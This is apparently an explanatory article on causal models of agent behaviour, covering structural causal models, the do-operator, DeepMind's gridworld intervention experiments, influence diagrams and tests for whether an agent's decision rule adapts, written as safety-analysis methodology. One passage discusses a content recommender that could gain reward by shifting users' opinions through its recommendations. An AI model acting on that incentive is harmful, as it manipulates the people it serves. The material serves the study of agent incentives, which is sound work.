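# Causal models of agent behaviour: testing what drives a policy by intervention

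## Agents, causal graphs and the do-operator

A causal model of agent behaviour is a diagram, with probabilities attached, of the features of a situation that make an agent act as it does. The agent may be a neural network steering a figure through a simulated maze, a robot in a warehouse, or a language model that calls tools. An analyst builds the model from recorded runs and from experiments that deliberately change some feature of the situation. The analyst can then use it to work out, for example, whether an agent walks to a reward because of the reward itself or because of the colour of the floor there. Records of undisturbed runs cannot settle that question if the reward and the colour always appear together.

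*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020), a technical report from the AI company DeepMind, combines two bodies of work to examine trained agents. It takes its description of agents from reinforcement learning, the training of programs by reward, and its theory of cause and effect from the work Judea Pearl surveys in *Causal inference in statistics* (2009).

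### The loop between agent and environment

Agent and environment take turns. At step t the environment is in a world state w_t, which in a gridworld (a simulated floor of square tiles) covers the positions of the walls, the reward and the agent itself. The agent receives only an observation o_t, perhaps the tiles next to it. The observation changes the agent's memory state m_t, the memory state gives rise to an action a_t, and the action helps to fix the next world state. Déletang and colleagues write the loop as four conditional probabilities, where "~" reads "drawn from":

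```
world state    w_t ~ P(w_t | w_{t-1}, a_{t-1})
observation    o_t ~ P(o_t | w_t)
memory state   m_t ~ P(m_t | m_{t-1}, o_t)
action         a_t ~ P(a_t | m_t)
```

The first two lines describe the environment and the last two describe the agent. Together, the last two make up the agent's policy, which is the rule, possibly random, for turning what it has observed into its next action. The world state does not appear in the line for the action, so the world can affect the action only through the agent's observations. Similarly, the agent's memory can affect the world only through its actions, because the memory state does not appear in the line for the world.

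One simulated pass through this loop, from a start state to an end, is a rollout. Chance can enter at every line and every step, which makes rollouts awkward to compare, and the report therefore rewrites the loop so that all the chance sits in one place:

```
w_t = W(w_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, ω)      o_t = O(w_t, ω)
m_t = M(m_{t-1}, o_t, ω)          a_t = A(m_t, ω)
```

W, O, M and A are now deterministic functions, and ω is a random seed. Suppose a memory state gives "step left" a probability of 0.7. In the rewritten version, the seed determines a number between 0 and 1, and the agent steps left if that number is below 0.7. Over many seeds the frequencies are the same as before, but a fixed seed always produces the same rollout. Programs mostly work this way already, since they take their random numbers from a seeded generator. An analyst who controls the seed can change it to get a new rollout,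 or keep it and alter the state at the second step to see how the rollout changes from there.

### Structural causal models

The rewritten loop is an instance of a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives the current formal definition, which has four parts. The first two are a set of exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and a set of endogenous variables, whose values the model determines. The third is a set of functions, one for each endogenous variable, that compute it from other endogenous variables and from exogenous ones. The fourth is a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, which is the source of all randomness in the model.

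Taken whole, the loop is far too big to explain anything to anyone. A hundred steps already give four hundred variables, and a single memory state may consist of more than a hundred numbers. The analyst instead picks a few features of the run and writes a structural causal model over those. Déletang and colleagues illustrate this with three variables, of which X comes before Y and Y before Z:

```
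X = f_X(U_X)
Y = f_Y(X, U_Y)
Z = f_Z(X, Y, U_Z)
```

In a maze, X might be a cue at the entrance, Y the side of the corridor the agent is walking on midway, and Z the arm where the episode ends. The U terms are noise, which covers everything else that makes one run differ from another. The equations induce the probabilities P(X), P(Y | X) and P(Z | X, Y), which the analyst can also supply directly or estimate from rollouts. If the noise terms are independent, the product of these three probabilities is the probability of any given combination of values for X, Y and Z.

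The model's graph has one node per endogenous variable and an arrow into each variable from every variable that its function takes as an input. Here the arrows are X → Y, X → Z and Y → Z. A dashed double-headed arrow joins two variables that share a source of noise. Pearl points out that the assumptions lie in the missing arrows, because a missing arrow rules out a direct influence, while an arrow allows for one that the data may show to be weak or zero. An analyst who deletes X → Z from the maze model assumes that the cue affects the final choice only through the agent's position midway.

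The equals sign in these equations stands for an assignment, so the two sides cannot be swapped. Pearl's example is a disease of severity x and a symptom of severity y, related by y = βx + u. Algebra permits the rearrangement x = (y − u)/β, which could be read as saying that the symptom causes the disease. In the 1920s the geneticist Sewall Wright added arrows to his equations to rule out such readings.

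### The do-operator

An intervention, written do(Y = y), sets Y to the value y by force. In the model it replaces the equation for Y and leaves the other equations alone:

```
X = f_X(U_X)
Y = y
Z = f_Z(X, Y, U_Z)
```

Removing the old equation for Y also removes the arrow from X to Y and the influence of the noise term U_Y. In the maze, this would correspond to an analyst pushing the agent against the left wall halfway down the corridor and then letting it carry on. The cue stays the same, and the agent then chooses an arm by whatever process it had before the push.

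The do-operator assumes that the other equations stay the same when the equation for Y is replaced. Pearl calls such equations "autonomous", and the analyst has to show that the assumption holds in a given experiment. If the push also blanked out the agent's view for several steps, it would have changed the equation for Z as well as the one for Y, and do(Y = y) would no longer describe what the analyst did.

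With independent noise terms, the effect on the probabilities is simple. The factor P(Y | X) drops out of the product and the other factors stay. For the final variable Z this gives two formulas that differ in a single place:

```
P(Z = z | Y = y)      =  Σ_x  P(Z = z | X = x, Y = y) · P(X = x | Y = y)
P(Z = z | do(Y = y))  =  Σ_x  P(Z = z | X = x, Y = y) · P(X = x)
```

The cue influences where the agent goes, so seeing the agent on the left is evidence about which cue it met. The first formula therefore weights the cues by P(X = x | Y = y). Pushing the agent to the left provides no such evidence, and it does not alter the cue, which came earlier. So P(X = x | do(Y = y)) = P(X = x), and the second formula keeps these original weights.

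### Three kinds of query

A query about association concerns which values tend to occur together when nobody intervenes. In Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the example is that a shopper who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy dental floss as well. For an agent, the answer is an observational probability such as P(Z = z | Y = y), estimated from runs in which nobody set Y.

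The answer to a query about intervention is an interventional probability such as P(Z = z | do(Y = y)), the probability that Z = z when someone sets Y to y. The most direct way to estimate it is to carry out the intervention many times and count how often Z = z.

Counterfactual queries concern one particular past run. For example, given that the agent walked on the left and ended in the left arm, we can ask where it would have ended had it walked on the right. The probability that it would have ended in the right arm is P(Z_r = right | Y = left, Z = left), where Z_r is the value Z would take if Y were set to "right". *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes that interventional queries typically concern future events, while counterfactual queries concern events that have already happened. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the difference with a driver. Whether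 braking hard will avoid an accident is an interventional question, and whether braking hard prevented the accident is a counterfactual one. Each kind of query requires stronger assumptions than the one before, as *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) explains.

### A worked example

The following case is invented. A warehouse robot drives down an aisle and turns when its range sensor reports that the aisle is blocked. There is also a lamp at the end of the aisle, wired so that it is red exactly when the aisle is blocked and off otherwise. The robot's program takes no input from the lamp. The aisle is blocked in half of all runs, and the sensor makes no mistakes. With B for "blocked", L for "lamp red" and T for "turns", each equal to 1 or 0, the model is:

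```
B = U_B,  with P(U_B = 1) = 0.5
L = B
T = B
```

An observer sees the robot turn every time the lamp is red and never when it is off, so P(turn | lamp red) = 1. If the analyst instead switches the lamp to red by hand, whatever the state of the aisle, the equation L = B becomes L = 1. B is still 1 half the time and T still equals B, so P(turn | do(lamp red)) = 0.5. Forcing the lamp off also gives 0.5, so the lamp has no effect on turning. The perfect association came from the blocked aisle, a confounder, which is a common cause that makes two variables vary together without either causing the other.

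A second invented robot shows why the intervention is needed. It has no range sensor and its program follows the lamp, so its third equation is T = L.

| Probability that the robot turns | Robot steered by range sensor | Robot steered by lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp observed to be red | 1 | 1 |
| Lamp observed to be off | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp set to red | 0.5 | 1 |
| Lamp set to off | 0.5 | 0 |
| Lamp was red and robot turned; had the lamp been off | 1 | 0 |

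The robots behave identically in the first two rows, and no number of undisturbed runs would distinguish them. A hundred runs with the lamp forced to red would, because the first robot would turn in about fifty of them and the second in all hundred. Blocking the aisle with a pallet instead would not distinguish them, because the lamp's own equation would still be in place. The lamp would go red too, and both robots would turn every time.

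The bottom row shows the counterfactual, which for the first robot differs from the intervention in the row above. When we set the lamp to off in a fresh run, we don't know whether the aisle is blocked, so the value is 0.5. In the past run, we know from the red lamp that the aisle was blocked, so the robot would have turned even if the lamp had been off.

Observation alone can also mislead about whether an effect is positive or negative. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic where patients' ages are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to patients aged 0.8 or older and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients on treatment 0 recover if they are younger than 0.4, and treatment 1 lowers that limit by Δ. With Δ = 0.1, none of the patients observed on treatment 0 recover, since they are all 0.8 or older, while 37.5% of those on treatment 1 do. But if the clinic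 gave everyone treatment 0, 40% would recover, compared with 30% if it gave everyone treatment 1.

### Where the approach comes from

The problem of working out a mechanism from outside is older than machine learning. Déletang and colleagues at DeepMind trace it to early circuit theory and then to cybernetics, the mid-century study of control and communication in machines and animals. One of the founding texts of cybernetics, W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), has a chapter on the "black box" problem, in which an engineer is given a sealed box with input and output terminals. The engineer may apply any voltages or shocks to the box and must deduce as much as possible about its contents. Ashby extends the problem to a psychologist studying a rat in a maze. The DeepMind researchers later did something similar with trained networks in simulated mazes.

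Ashby's experimenter keeps a protocol, a dated record of input and output states, and everything the experimenter can learn about the box is some recoding of that record. Black-box tests therefore cannot distinguish between mechanisms that behave identically. Ashby's example is a network of relays that conducts current if and only if two relays are both energised. Two contacts in series behave this way, but so do indefinitely many other networks.

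Cybernetics lacked a formal way to connect manipulations with statistical evidence. Wright's path diagrams were a beginning, and economists, among them Trygve Haavelmo in 1943, proposed representing an intervention as a change to a model's equations. Pearl's framework generalised this to equations of any form. A probability distribution does not determine how it would change under new conditions, so in Pearl's account, a causal conclusion from purely observational data always rests on some causal assumption that those data cannot test.

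The DeepMind researchers say they wrote their 2021 report because they had too often misread agents' behaviour for lack of a rigorous method. They want AI systems to undergo causal studies like those used to test new medical treatments. They aim to let analysts explain, predict and prevent failures using simple statements such as "the agent prefers green over red apples".

The report works through six small gridworld experiments. Two use T-shaped mazes. One of these tests whether an agent follows the reward or the type of floor, and the other tests whether it remembers a cue or stores the information in its own position. A third experiment moves the reward around a room to see where the agent still finds it. The remaining three examine what an agent would have done had a different gate been open, which of two agents moving in step is the leader, and whether the state of a door affects an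 agent's decision to pick up a key. The agents are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, and the person who trains an agent shares no information with the person who analyses it. According to the researchers, observation alone could not have answered any of the six questions. They also expected the method to carry over to language models such as GPT-3, though they thought the right hypotheses and interventions might be harder to find there.

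### The analyst's model and the agent's own

The analyst builds the causal model, and its variables are the analyst's summaries of a run. Some of them, such as the hypothesis "this agent avoids lava", correspond to nothing recorded in the run. Déletang and colleagues say that their explanations rely on simplified concepts rather than the true underlying mechanisms, such as the activations of individual neurons. They manipulate only the environment and the agent's behaviour, but note that an analyst could also intervene on an agent's internal state.

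An agent may or may not have a causal model of its own. Bareinboim and colleagues describe agents that plan with a causal diagram of their environment, which is itself a structural causal model that the agent cannot see. The sensor-driven robot in the warehouse has no such diagram. Its program is a single rule that sets the wheels from the sensor reading, without representing the lamp or predicting what will follow a turn. The three equations for B, L and T still describe the robot correctly, so their accuracy is not evidence that it contains anything like them. Whether behaviour can ever reveal an agent's world model, meaning a model that predicts how the environment changes after each action, is a separate question.

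## Choosing the variables and the graph, and testing rival graphs

The analyst has to choose a few features of a rollout as variables. A poor choice can lead to wrong answers about interventions, however many rollouts there are.

### From a rollout to a few variables

A short program can compute most variables from the record of a run. For the maze with a cue at the entrance, Déletang and colleagues use F for the type of floor tile that serves as the cue (grass or sand), P for the half of the corridor the agent is walking in at a chosen step, and T for the terminal state (the left or right arm). A thousand rollouts then become a table with a thousand rows and three columns.

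Hypothesis variables, such as "this agent prefers red", represent things that can't be observed directly in a run. The analyst gives each hypothesis a starting probability, draws an arrow from it to the behaviour it would explain, and revises the probability as evidence comes in. This only works if the analyst knows how an agent with that preference would behave. To learn this in a maze experiment with red and green rewards, the DeepMind researchers trained one agent to collect red and another to collect green, and recorded what each did. The analyst can't change a hypothesis variable by editing the maze, only by retraining the agent or using a different one.

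No situation has a single correct set of variables. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) call the choice partly subjective, but say that once a modeller has made it, the world determines which equations are right. They therefore judge a set of variables by its results, rejecting it if its equations mispredict interventions or cannot express them. Their examples are mostly puzzles about what caused a particular event, such as a forest fire or a broken bottle, but the rules they draw also apply to agents.

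### Rules for a usable set

The variables should be logically independent, so that any combination of their values is possible. In Halpern and Hitchcock's example, one variable records whether Martha says "hello" and another whether she says "hello" loudly. Setting the first to "no" and the second to "yes" is meaningless. A maze model with one variable for "entered the left half" and another for "touched the left wall" has the same problem. Replacing them with one variable that has three values (right half, left half away from the wall, against the left wall) fixes it.

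Modellers can sometimes fix a dependence between variables by choosing variables that describe something else. Suppose a train can take either of two tracks to a station. "Train on left track" and "train on right track" cannot both be true, so they are not independent. Halpern and Hitchcock replace them with "left track blocked" and "right track blocked", which can take any combination of values.

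A variable's values should be mutually exclusive and cover every case. If some episodes time out before the agent reaches either arm, T needs a third value for those episodes. Discarding them would limit the model to episodes in which the agent reaches an arm.

The values also have to be fine enough for the other variables in the model. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a stuck door that opens only if the owner gives it a solid push. Two values, "solid push" and "no solid push", are enough to model the door. If any push also triggers an alarm, the variable needs three values: no push, normal push and solid push. In the maze, "left half" may be too coarse if the agent behaves differently next to the wall than one tile away, because do(P = left) would then describe two interventions with different results.

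Feedback loops need separate variables for separate times. Halpern and Hitchcock's example is a careless camper who will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and who will start a fire if he goes. With a single variable for "fire", the equations are C = 1 − fire and fire = C, which no values satisfy. With M for a fire in May and J for a fire in June, they become:

```
C = 1 − M
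J = C × (1 − M)
```

The model no longer has a loop, and it correctly implies that only the state of the forest in May affects the camper's plans. Such loops are common in agent behaviour because what an agent sees depends on where it is, and where it goes next depends on what it sees. Separate variables for the position at step 3, the observation at step 4 and the position at step 8 form a chain without a loop.

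Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) stress in *Discovering Agents* that every variable also needs a defined way to measure it and a defined way to set it. An analyst with a simulator can swap the tile at the entrance or move the agent to the other side of the corridor, though moving the agent carelessly can change more than its position. "How much the agent attends to the tile" doesn't meet this requirement unless someone specifies what to record and what to change.

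Modellers must also decide how many variables to include. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine a series of models, each with one more variable than the last. If the answer to the modeller's question stops changing from some model onwards, that is a strong reason to accept that model as sufficient. They suspect that adding a variable changes the answer only if it opens a new path in the graph, but they had no general proof. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) repeats their remark that building a good model is still more of an art than a science, and warns that modellers can abuse the freedom to choose variables.

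### What the arrow from cue to terminal state covers

The arrow F → T in the maze model looks like a statement about the agent. In fact it also covers the environment. The probability behind it comes from adding up whole rollouts, and the probability of each rollout is a product of factors from both sides of the loop:

```
P(T = t | do(F = f))  =  Σ  (agent's factors) × (environment's factors)

summed over all rollouts that begin with tile f and end in arm t
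```

The agent's factors are the probabilities of its memory states and actions. The environment's factors are the probabilities of the world states and observations.

An invented example shows how the policy and the environment both affect where an agent ends up. After seeing grass, the agent tries to turn left with probability 0.95, but the junction is slippery and it slides into the opposite arm in 20% of attempts. It therefore ends on the left with probability 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77. On a dry floor, the same policy would give 0.95. A less reliable policy that tries to turn left 77% of the time would give 0.77 on a dry floor, the same result as the first policy on the slippery one. If a wall closed the left arm, every run would end on the right whatever the tile, so the arrow from the tile to the final arm would disappear without any change in the policy.

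For this reason, a behavioural model holds for an agent in a given environment. To describe the policy alone, an analyst can choose a variable closer to it, such as the first action at the junction, or test the policy in several environments.

### Influence diagrams and action influence models

Other researchers use causal influence diagrams, which separate the agent's decisions from the other variables. Square nodes are decisions, round nodes are chance variables and diamonds are utilities, the quantities that the agent is supposed to maximise. A dotted or dashed arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022), a DeepMind article by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, gives an example with an initial state, an action, a next state and a reward. A dashed arrow runs from the initial state to the action. Solid arrows run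 from the initial state and the action to the next state, and from the next state to the reward.

The decision node has no equation, so the analyst works out which decision rule would give the highest expected utility, and the diagram describes what an optimal agent would do. The diagram needs no rollouts and can be useful before anyone has trained an agent. The maze model with F, P and T, by contrast, describes what one trained agent did, including its mistakes.

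The main use of these diagrams is to find incentives. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define two kinds that the analyst can read from the graph. A variable carries a response incentive if a change in it would affect the optimal decision, and an instrumental control incentive if the agent can influence its own utility through that variable. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) had already worked from the structure of the interaction, ignoring the exact probabilities. Everitt (2020), in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, judged that the 2019 criteria overstated the incentives that shape a policy, and combined influence diagrams with structural causal models to get more precise criteria.

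Kenton and colleagues conclude that analysts can trust incentives read from a graph only if nothing else in the system shapes the rules that govern the chance and utility variables. Their example is a proposed content recommender that is rewarded for clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by shifting those opinions. Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, had earlier concluded with other colleagues that the design was safe in this respect, because no path in the diagram leads from the recommendation through the user's changed opinion to the utility. When developers fit the user model to past clicks, however, the model depends on how people react to recommendations, and so does the policy trained on it. The diagram is the same whether or not the model is fitted this way.

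Action influence models serve a different purpose, explaining an agent's actions to its users. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal and colleagues (2019) attach an action to every arrow of a structural causal model. A state variable then has one equation for each action, or set of actions, that influences it. To answer "why did the agent do A rather than B?", the program computes what would have followed from B, compares it with what followed from A, and puts the difference into a sentence template. Madumal and colleagues tested this on agents playing the strategy game StarCraft II. The survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that people who received these explanations predicted the agent's behaviour better and were more satisfied than people in the comparison groups, but did not trust the agent significantly more.

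The arrows in these models describe what actions do to the game. The models explain a choice by its consequences, which assumes that the agent chose it for those consequences. A model such as F → T does not require this assumption. The original models also needed a person to draw the graph, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies as a shortcoming. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) presents a method that learns the graph from data, although someone still has to divide the environment into variables first.

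### When the direction of an arrow is unknown

In the maze, the order of events determines the direction of the arrows, because the tile comes before the position and the position before the arm. The "mimic" experiment of Déletang and colleagues removes this ordering. A blue agent and a red agent stand in a corridor, and both step left or right at the same moment. One leads by choosing a direction at random, and the other imitates it within the same time step, with occasional errors. The analyst has to find out which one leads.

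Let B be blue's step, R red's step, and L the variable for which agent leads. Suppose the imitator steps the opposite way from the leader 10% of the time. If blue leads, the probability that both go left is P(B = left) × P(R = left | B = left) = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If red leads, it is P(R = left) × P(B = left | R = left), which is also 0.45. The two hypotheses also give equal probabilities for the other three combinations. Any joint distribution of two variables factorises both ways, so watching more runs cannot show which agent leads. The researchers gave each hypothesis a starting probability of 0.5, and it was still 0.5 after any observed pair of steps.

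They then forced red to step left. If blue leads, this has no effect on blue, which still goes left half the time. If red leads, blue will imitate the forced step, apart from errors. Bayes' rule weights each hypothesis by the probability it gives to what blue did. The starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel:

```

P(B | blue leads)
P(blue leads | do(R = left), B) = ------------------------------------------------
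                                  P(B | blue leads) + P(B | red leads, R = left)
```

The probability of red's own step appears nowhere in this formula, because the analyst chose that step. With e for the imitator's error rate, the two possible results are:

```
blue also goes left:   0.5 / (0.5 + 1 − e)
blue goes right:       0.5 / (0.5 + e)
```

| Probability that blue leads, after red's forced step to the left | Blue also goes left | Blue goes right |
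|---|---|---|
| Reported by Déletang and colleagues | 0.361 | 0.823 |
| Arithmetic with an error rate of 10% | 0.357 | 0.833 |
| Arithmetic with an error rate of 5% | 0.345 | 0.909 |

Only the first row comes from the DeepMind report; the last two are calculated from the formulas above. The 5% row is based on the report's description of an imitator that samples a random action 10% of the time. With two directions, a random action matches the leader's half the time, so the error rate should be about 5%. But solving the two formulas for the error rate and blue's share of left steps, using the published numbers, gives about 10.7% and 50.5%. Red would have gone left in roughly 500 of the 1,000 rollouts, so the standard error on a true rate of 5% would be about one percentage point, too small to explain the gap. The imitator therefore probably went the wrong way in about 10% of steps.

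If blue goes along with one forced step, that is only weak evidence that it follows, since a blue leader would have gone left half the time anyway. If a follower errs 10% of the time, each matching step multiplies the odds that blue leads by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Five matches lower the probability that blue leads from 0.5 to about 0.05. A mismatch multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.1 = 5, so two mismatches raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.96.

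The calculation compares only the hypotheses that the analyst has listed. Suppose that neither agent leads and both follow a hidden signal. Forcing red would then have no effect on blue, just as if blue led, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that blue was the leader. Forcing blue as well would reveal the mistake, because red would not follow. The DeepMind researchers similarly conclude from their experiment that the analyst has to propose several explanations of the same behaviour and then find a manipulation for which those explanations predict different results.

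With more variables, an analyst can test every possible arrow in turn, using a procedure that Kenton and colleagues call leave-one-out causal discovery. To test for an arrow from W to V, the analyst fixes all the other variables by intervention, varies W, and checks whether the distribution of V changes. Fixing the others prevents a second path from cancelling the effect. If varying W doesn't change the distribution of V under any setting of the other variables, there is no arrow.

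The procedure is correct but can require many comparisons. Five variables with two values each have 20 ordered pairs, and for each pair the other three variables have 8 settings, which makes up to 160 comparisons. Ten such variables need up to 23,040. Knowing the order of events removes many of these, since a later event cannot cause an earlier one. Observation sometimes helps too, because with three or more variables the pattern of associations may rule out some graphs, though it seldom leaves only one.

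### Learning a model by querying the agent

Verma and Srivastava (2021), in *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions*, automate the choice of experiments. Their program connects an agent to a simulator and sends the agent queries. Each query has a starting state and a plan, for example "the truck is at location 1; drive to location 2, then to location 3". The agent tries the plan in the simulator and returns the number of steps it completed and the state it ended up in.

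The program uses the answers to build a list of preconditions and effects for each action. Preconditions are the facts that must hold before the agent can carry out the action, and effects are the facts that the action changes. The user supplies the vocabulary of facts, such as "truck at location", and the agent supplies the names of its actions.

Choosing a starting state intervenes on the facts and reveals an action's preconditions, and putting the action into the plan intervenes on the agent's decision and reveals its effects. Verma and Srivastava compare this with learning from recordings alone, using the example of a driving robot. If the robot set off only from blue locations in the recordings, a learner might conclude that it can only leave from blue locations. A query can put the truck at a location of another colour and ask the robot to drive. If it drives, a blue location is not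 a precondition. Recordings that contain only trips within one city also cannot show whether the start and the destination have to be in the same city.

In tests on ten standard planning problems, the number of queries rose with the size of the problem, from 17 for the smallest (three actions and five possible conditions) to 535 for the largest (ten actions and a hundred conditions). The researchers also tested FAMA, which learns from recorded runs, on randomly generated runs. It sometimes came close to the right model sooner than the query-based program, but its accuracy fluctuated as they added data, so it was hard to know when to stop. Two further tests used simulators that report their state as images. The query-based program found the correct model in both, averaging 201 queries in one and 252 in the other.

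These results assume that the setting is stationary (the agent's actions keep the same preconditions and effects throughout), fully observable and deterministic. In a deterministic setting, a single failed step proves that some precondition was missing. With an agent that errs at random, like the imitator in the corridor, one failure would prove very little, and the program would have to repeat each query many times.

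The method also requires an agent that will carry out a plan someone else has written, whereas a maze policy picks its own actions. The resulting model covers only what the agent can do. If a robot can drive to either of two depots, the model lists both trips as possible but doesn't show which one the robot would choose.

### Testing whether the decision rule adapts

All the graphs so far take the agent's decision rule as fixed. Kenton and colleagues instead ask what the rule depends on. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water very well, but it is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

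In their example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.30. The experimenter then changes q to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn this over many episodes. Trying to go left now gets the cheese with probability 0.70, and trying to go right with probability 0.30. A mouse that switches to going left has adapted its rule to the new consequences of its actions.

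Kenton and colleagues represent this by adding a second layer to the graph. Each ordinary variable gets a mechanism variable, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism variables here are the mouse's decision rule, the iciness of the floor and the distribution of the cheese. Arrows run from the iciness and the cheese distribution to the decision rule, because the rule responds to both.

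An intervention on a mechanism lasts for many episodes, long enough for the mouse to adjust, whereas do(P = left) in the maze changes one variable in one episode and leaves the agent no time to change its rule. Moving the cheese once, without warning, would show what the mouse's present rule leads to, but not whether the rule can adapt.

The change must also be large enough to alter the mouse's best choice. If p falls from 0.75 to 0.6, going right still gives the mouse a 58% chance of the cheese. A perfectly adaptive mouse would behave as before, and an experimenter who tried only this change would wrongly conclude that the rule does not respond to the ice.

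A further experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to adapt to changes in the ice. This shows that its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. A second procedure uses a full set of such tests to label each variable as a decision, a utility or a chance variable, producing an influence diagram from experiments instead of the modeller's judgement. The labels still depend on the choice of variables. If the modeller leaves the cheese out of the model, the procedure labels the mouse's position as the utility.

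Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right diagram under five assumptions. Two of these are that every agent responds optimally to every intervention and that the experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way. Few real systems would meet either. A third assumption rules out separate agents that share a goal. If a human and a robot assistant have the same utility, the procedure wrongly identifies them as one agent.

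After training, a policy is normally frozen and will not adapt if its actions begin to have different effects. Under this definition, it is therefore generally not an agent, although the training process that produced it is. Likewise, a thermostat will carry on as before if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. A frozen policy can still respond to what it observes, for instance by turning left when it sees the reward on the left. It is then applying the same rule to a new observation, and F → T models that rule.

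Ryan Carey, who co-wrote *Agent Incentives* with Everitt, questioned whether the test applies to physical systems. He was commenting on *Discovering Agents* by zac_kenton (2022), an AI Alignment Forum post that summarises the paper. To apply the test, someone first has to decide which parts of the system count as a policy, and which of the policy's causes count as representing the effects of its actions. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. In his view, the definition is more useful for showing how hard it is to identify agents than for identifying them.

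Everitt agreed that the formalism relies on a division of the variables, but replied that a repeated game provides a natural one. He argued that a spinal reflex inherits its agency from evolution, much as the thermostat does from its designers. He also said he valued the work mainly for clarifying concepts, and that whether practical algorithms existed was "almost irrelevant" to this.

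## Running interventions and estimating probabilities from rollouts

A causal graph shows which variables may affect which, but not how strongly. The analyst estimates the probabilities by counting outcomes in rollouts, including rollouts in which the analyst has intervened to set a variable.

### From a seed to a count

Google DeepMind's *agent_debugger*, the published code for the experiments of Déletang and colleagues, treats an agent much as a programmer's debugger treats a program. The analyst runs the agent to a chosen step, changes something and lets it run on. The code works only with small gridworlds, but the procedure carries over to any agent that runs in a simulator. In outline:

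```
for seed = 0, 1, ..., 99:
    start a new episode from this seed
    run to step 3 and save the complete state
    branch 1: run on from the saved state, unchanged
    branch 2: make one change to the saved state, then run on
    record where each branch ends
```

The saved state has to include everything that changes during a rollout. If it omitted the number of steps left before a time limit, for example, the branches could differ for reasons unrelated to the analyst's intervention. In the Agent Debugger, the saved state contains the environment's state, the agent's memory and random seed, the last action, and the observation the agent is about to receive. It leaves out the neural network's weights, which stay the same.

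Each rollout depends on two random seeds. The environment seed determines the layout, such as where a key lies, and the agent seed determines which actions the agent samples from its action probabilities. Fixing both seeds reproduces the same rollout, though it may not when the agent is a language model accessed through a company's API. Varying only the agent seed shows how the agent behaves in one layout, and varying both shows how it behaves across layouts.

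A seed must control every random draw. The code's notebook for rerunning the experiments has a function that moves a reward to a random tile. The function picks the tile with Python's general random-number generator, which the saved seeds do not control, so the tile can change whenever someone reruns the notebook.

Two control runs can reveal faults of this kind. In the first, the analyst restores a saved state and continues without changing anything, and the agent should repeat its original actions exactly. In the second, the analyst replaces a grass tile with an identical one, which should also make no difference. If it does, the editing itself affects the agent, and the results of the real intervention are unreliable.

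Some runs may end before the chosen step. The Agent Debugger then starts a new episode and keeps counting steps, so the analyst has to check that the intervention is not applied in the wrong episode. If the analyst excludes these runs, the estimated probability applies only to episodes long enough to reach that step.

### Forced transitions need their own rollouts

All the rollouts from one start state form a tree, which splits wherever the agent or the environment can do different things. An intervention may add a new branch to this tree. Déletang and colleagues estimate the probabilities in such a branch from new rollouts that begin at the state the intervention produced.

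Suppose an agent sees a grass tile at the entrance of the maze and then walks along the left wall in all of 500 undisturbed runs. These runs contain no information about what it would do after seeing grass if it were at the right wall. To find out, the analyst has to move it there and count the outcomes again. When the DeepMind researchers did this with an agent that had no internal memory, they estimated a 0.107 probability that it would still reach the correct arm.

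To estimate how often the agent goes right by itself, the analyst should use only the runs without an intervention. If the analyst pushes the agent to the right in half of all runs and then pools all the runs, the agent will seem to prefer the right at least half the time, even if it never goes right by itself.

According to the DeepMind researchers, an intervention needs no special treatment if the agent sometimes makes the same transition by itself, because rollouts from that point already exist. Reusing those rollouts is safe if each point in the tree is a complete state, including the agent's memory. It is riskier if the point is a summary variable such as "right half of the corridor". An agent that walks on the right after grass in 2% of runs may do so because it misread the tile. Its memory would then differ from that of an agent that read the tile correctly and was pushed to the right,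 and it might choose a different arm. Running new rollouts in which the agent is forced to the right avoids this problem.

### What the analyst can change, and what to check

For a forced value to count as do(X = x), the choice of x must not depend on how the run is going. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, call this condition intervention independence. The control signal alone must set the value, regardless of the variable's usual causes and its noise term. If the condition holds and the other equations stay the same, counting outcomes after the intervention estimates the interventional probability. The notebook's version of the corridor test meets the condition because it forces the same two steps towards the right-hand wall in every run, wherever the agent was walking, and sorts the runs by cue afterwards. If the analyst pushed only agents that seemed to hesitate,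 the pushed runs would not be typical of the rest. In Chang and Geng's example of a failure, someone studying a language model's reasoning "intervenes" by having the same model rephrase the prompt.

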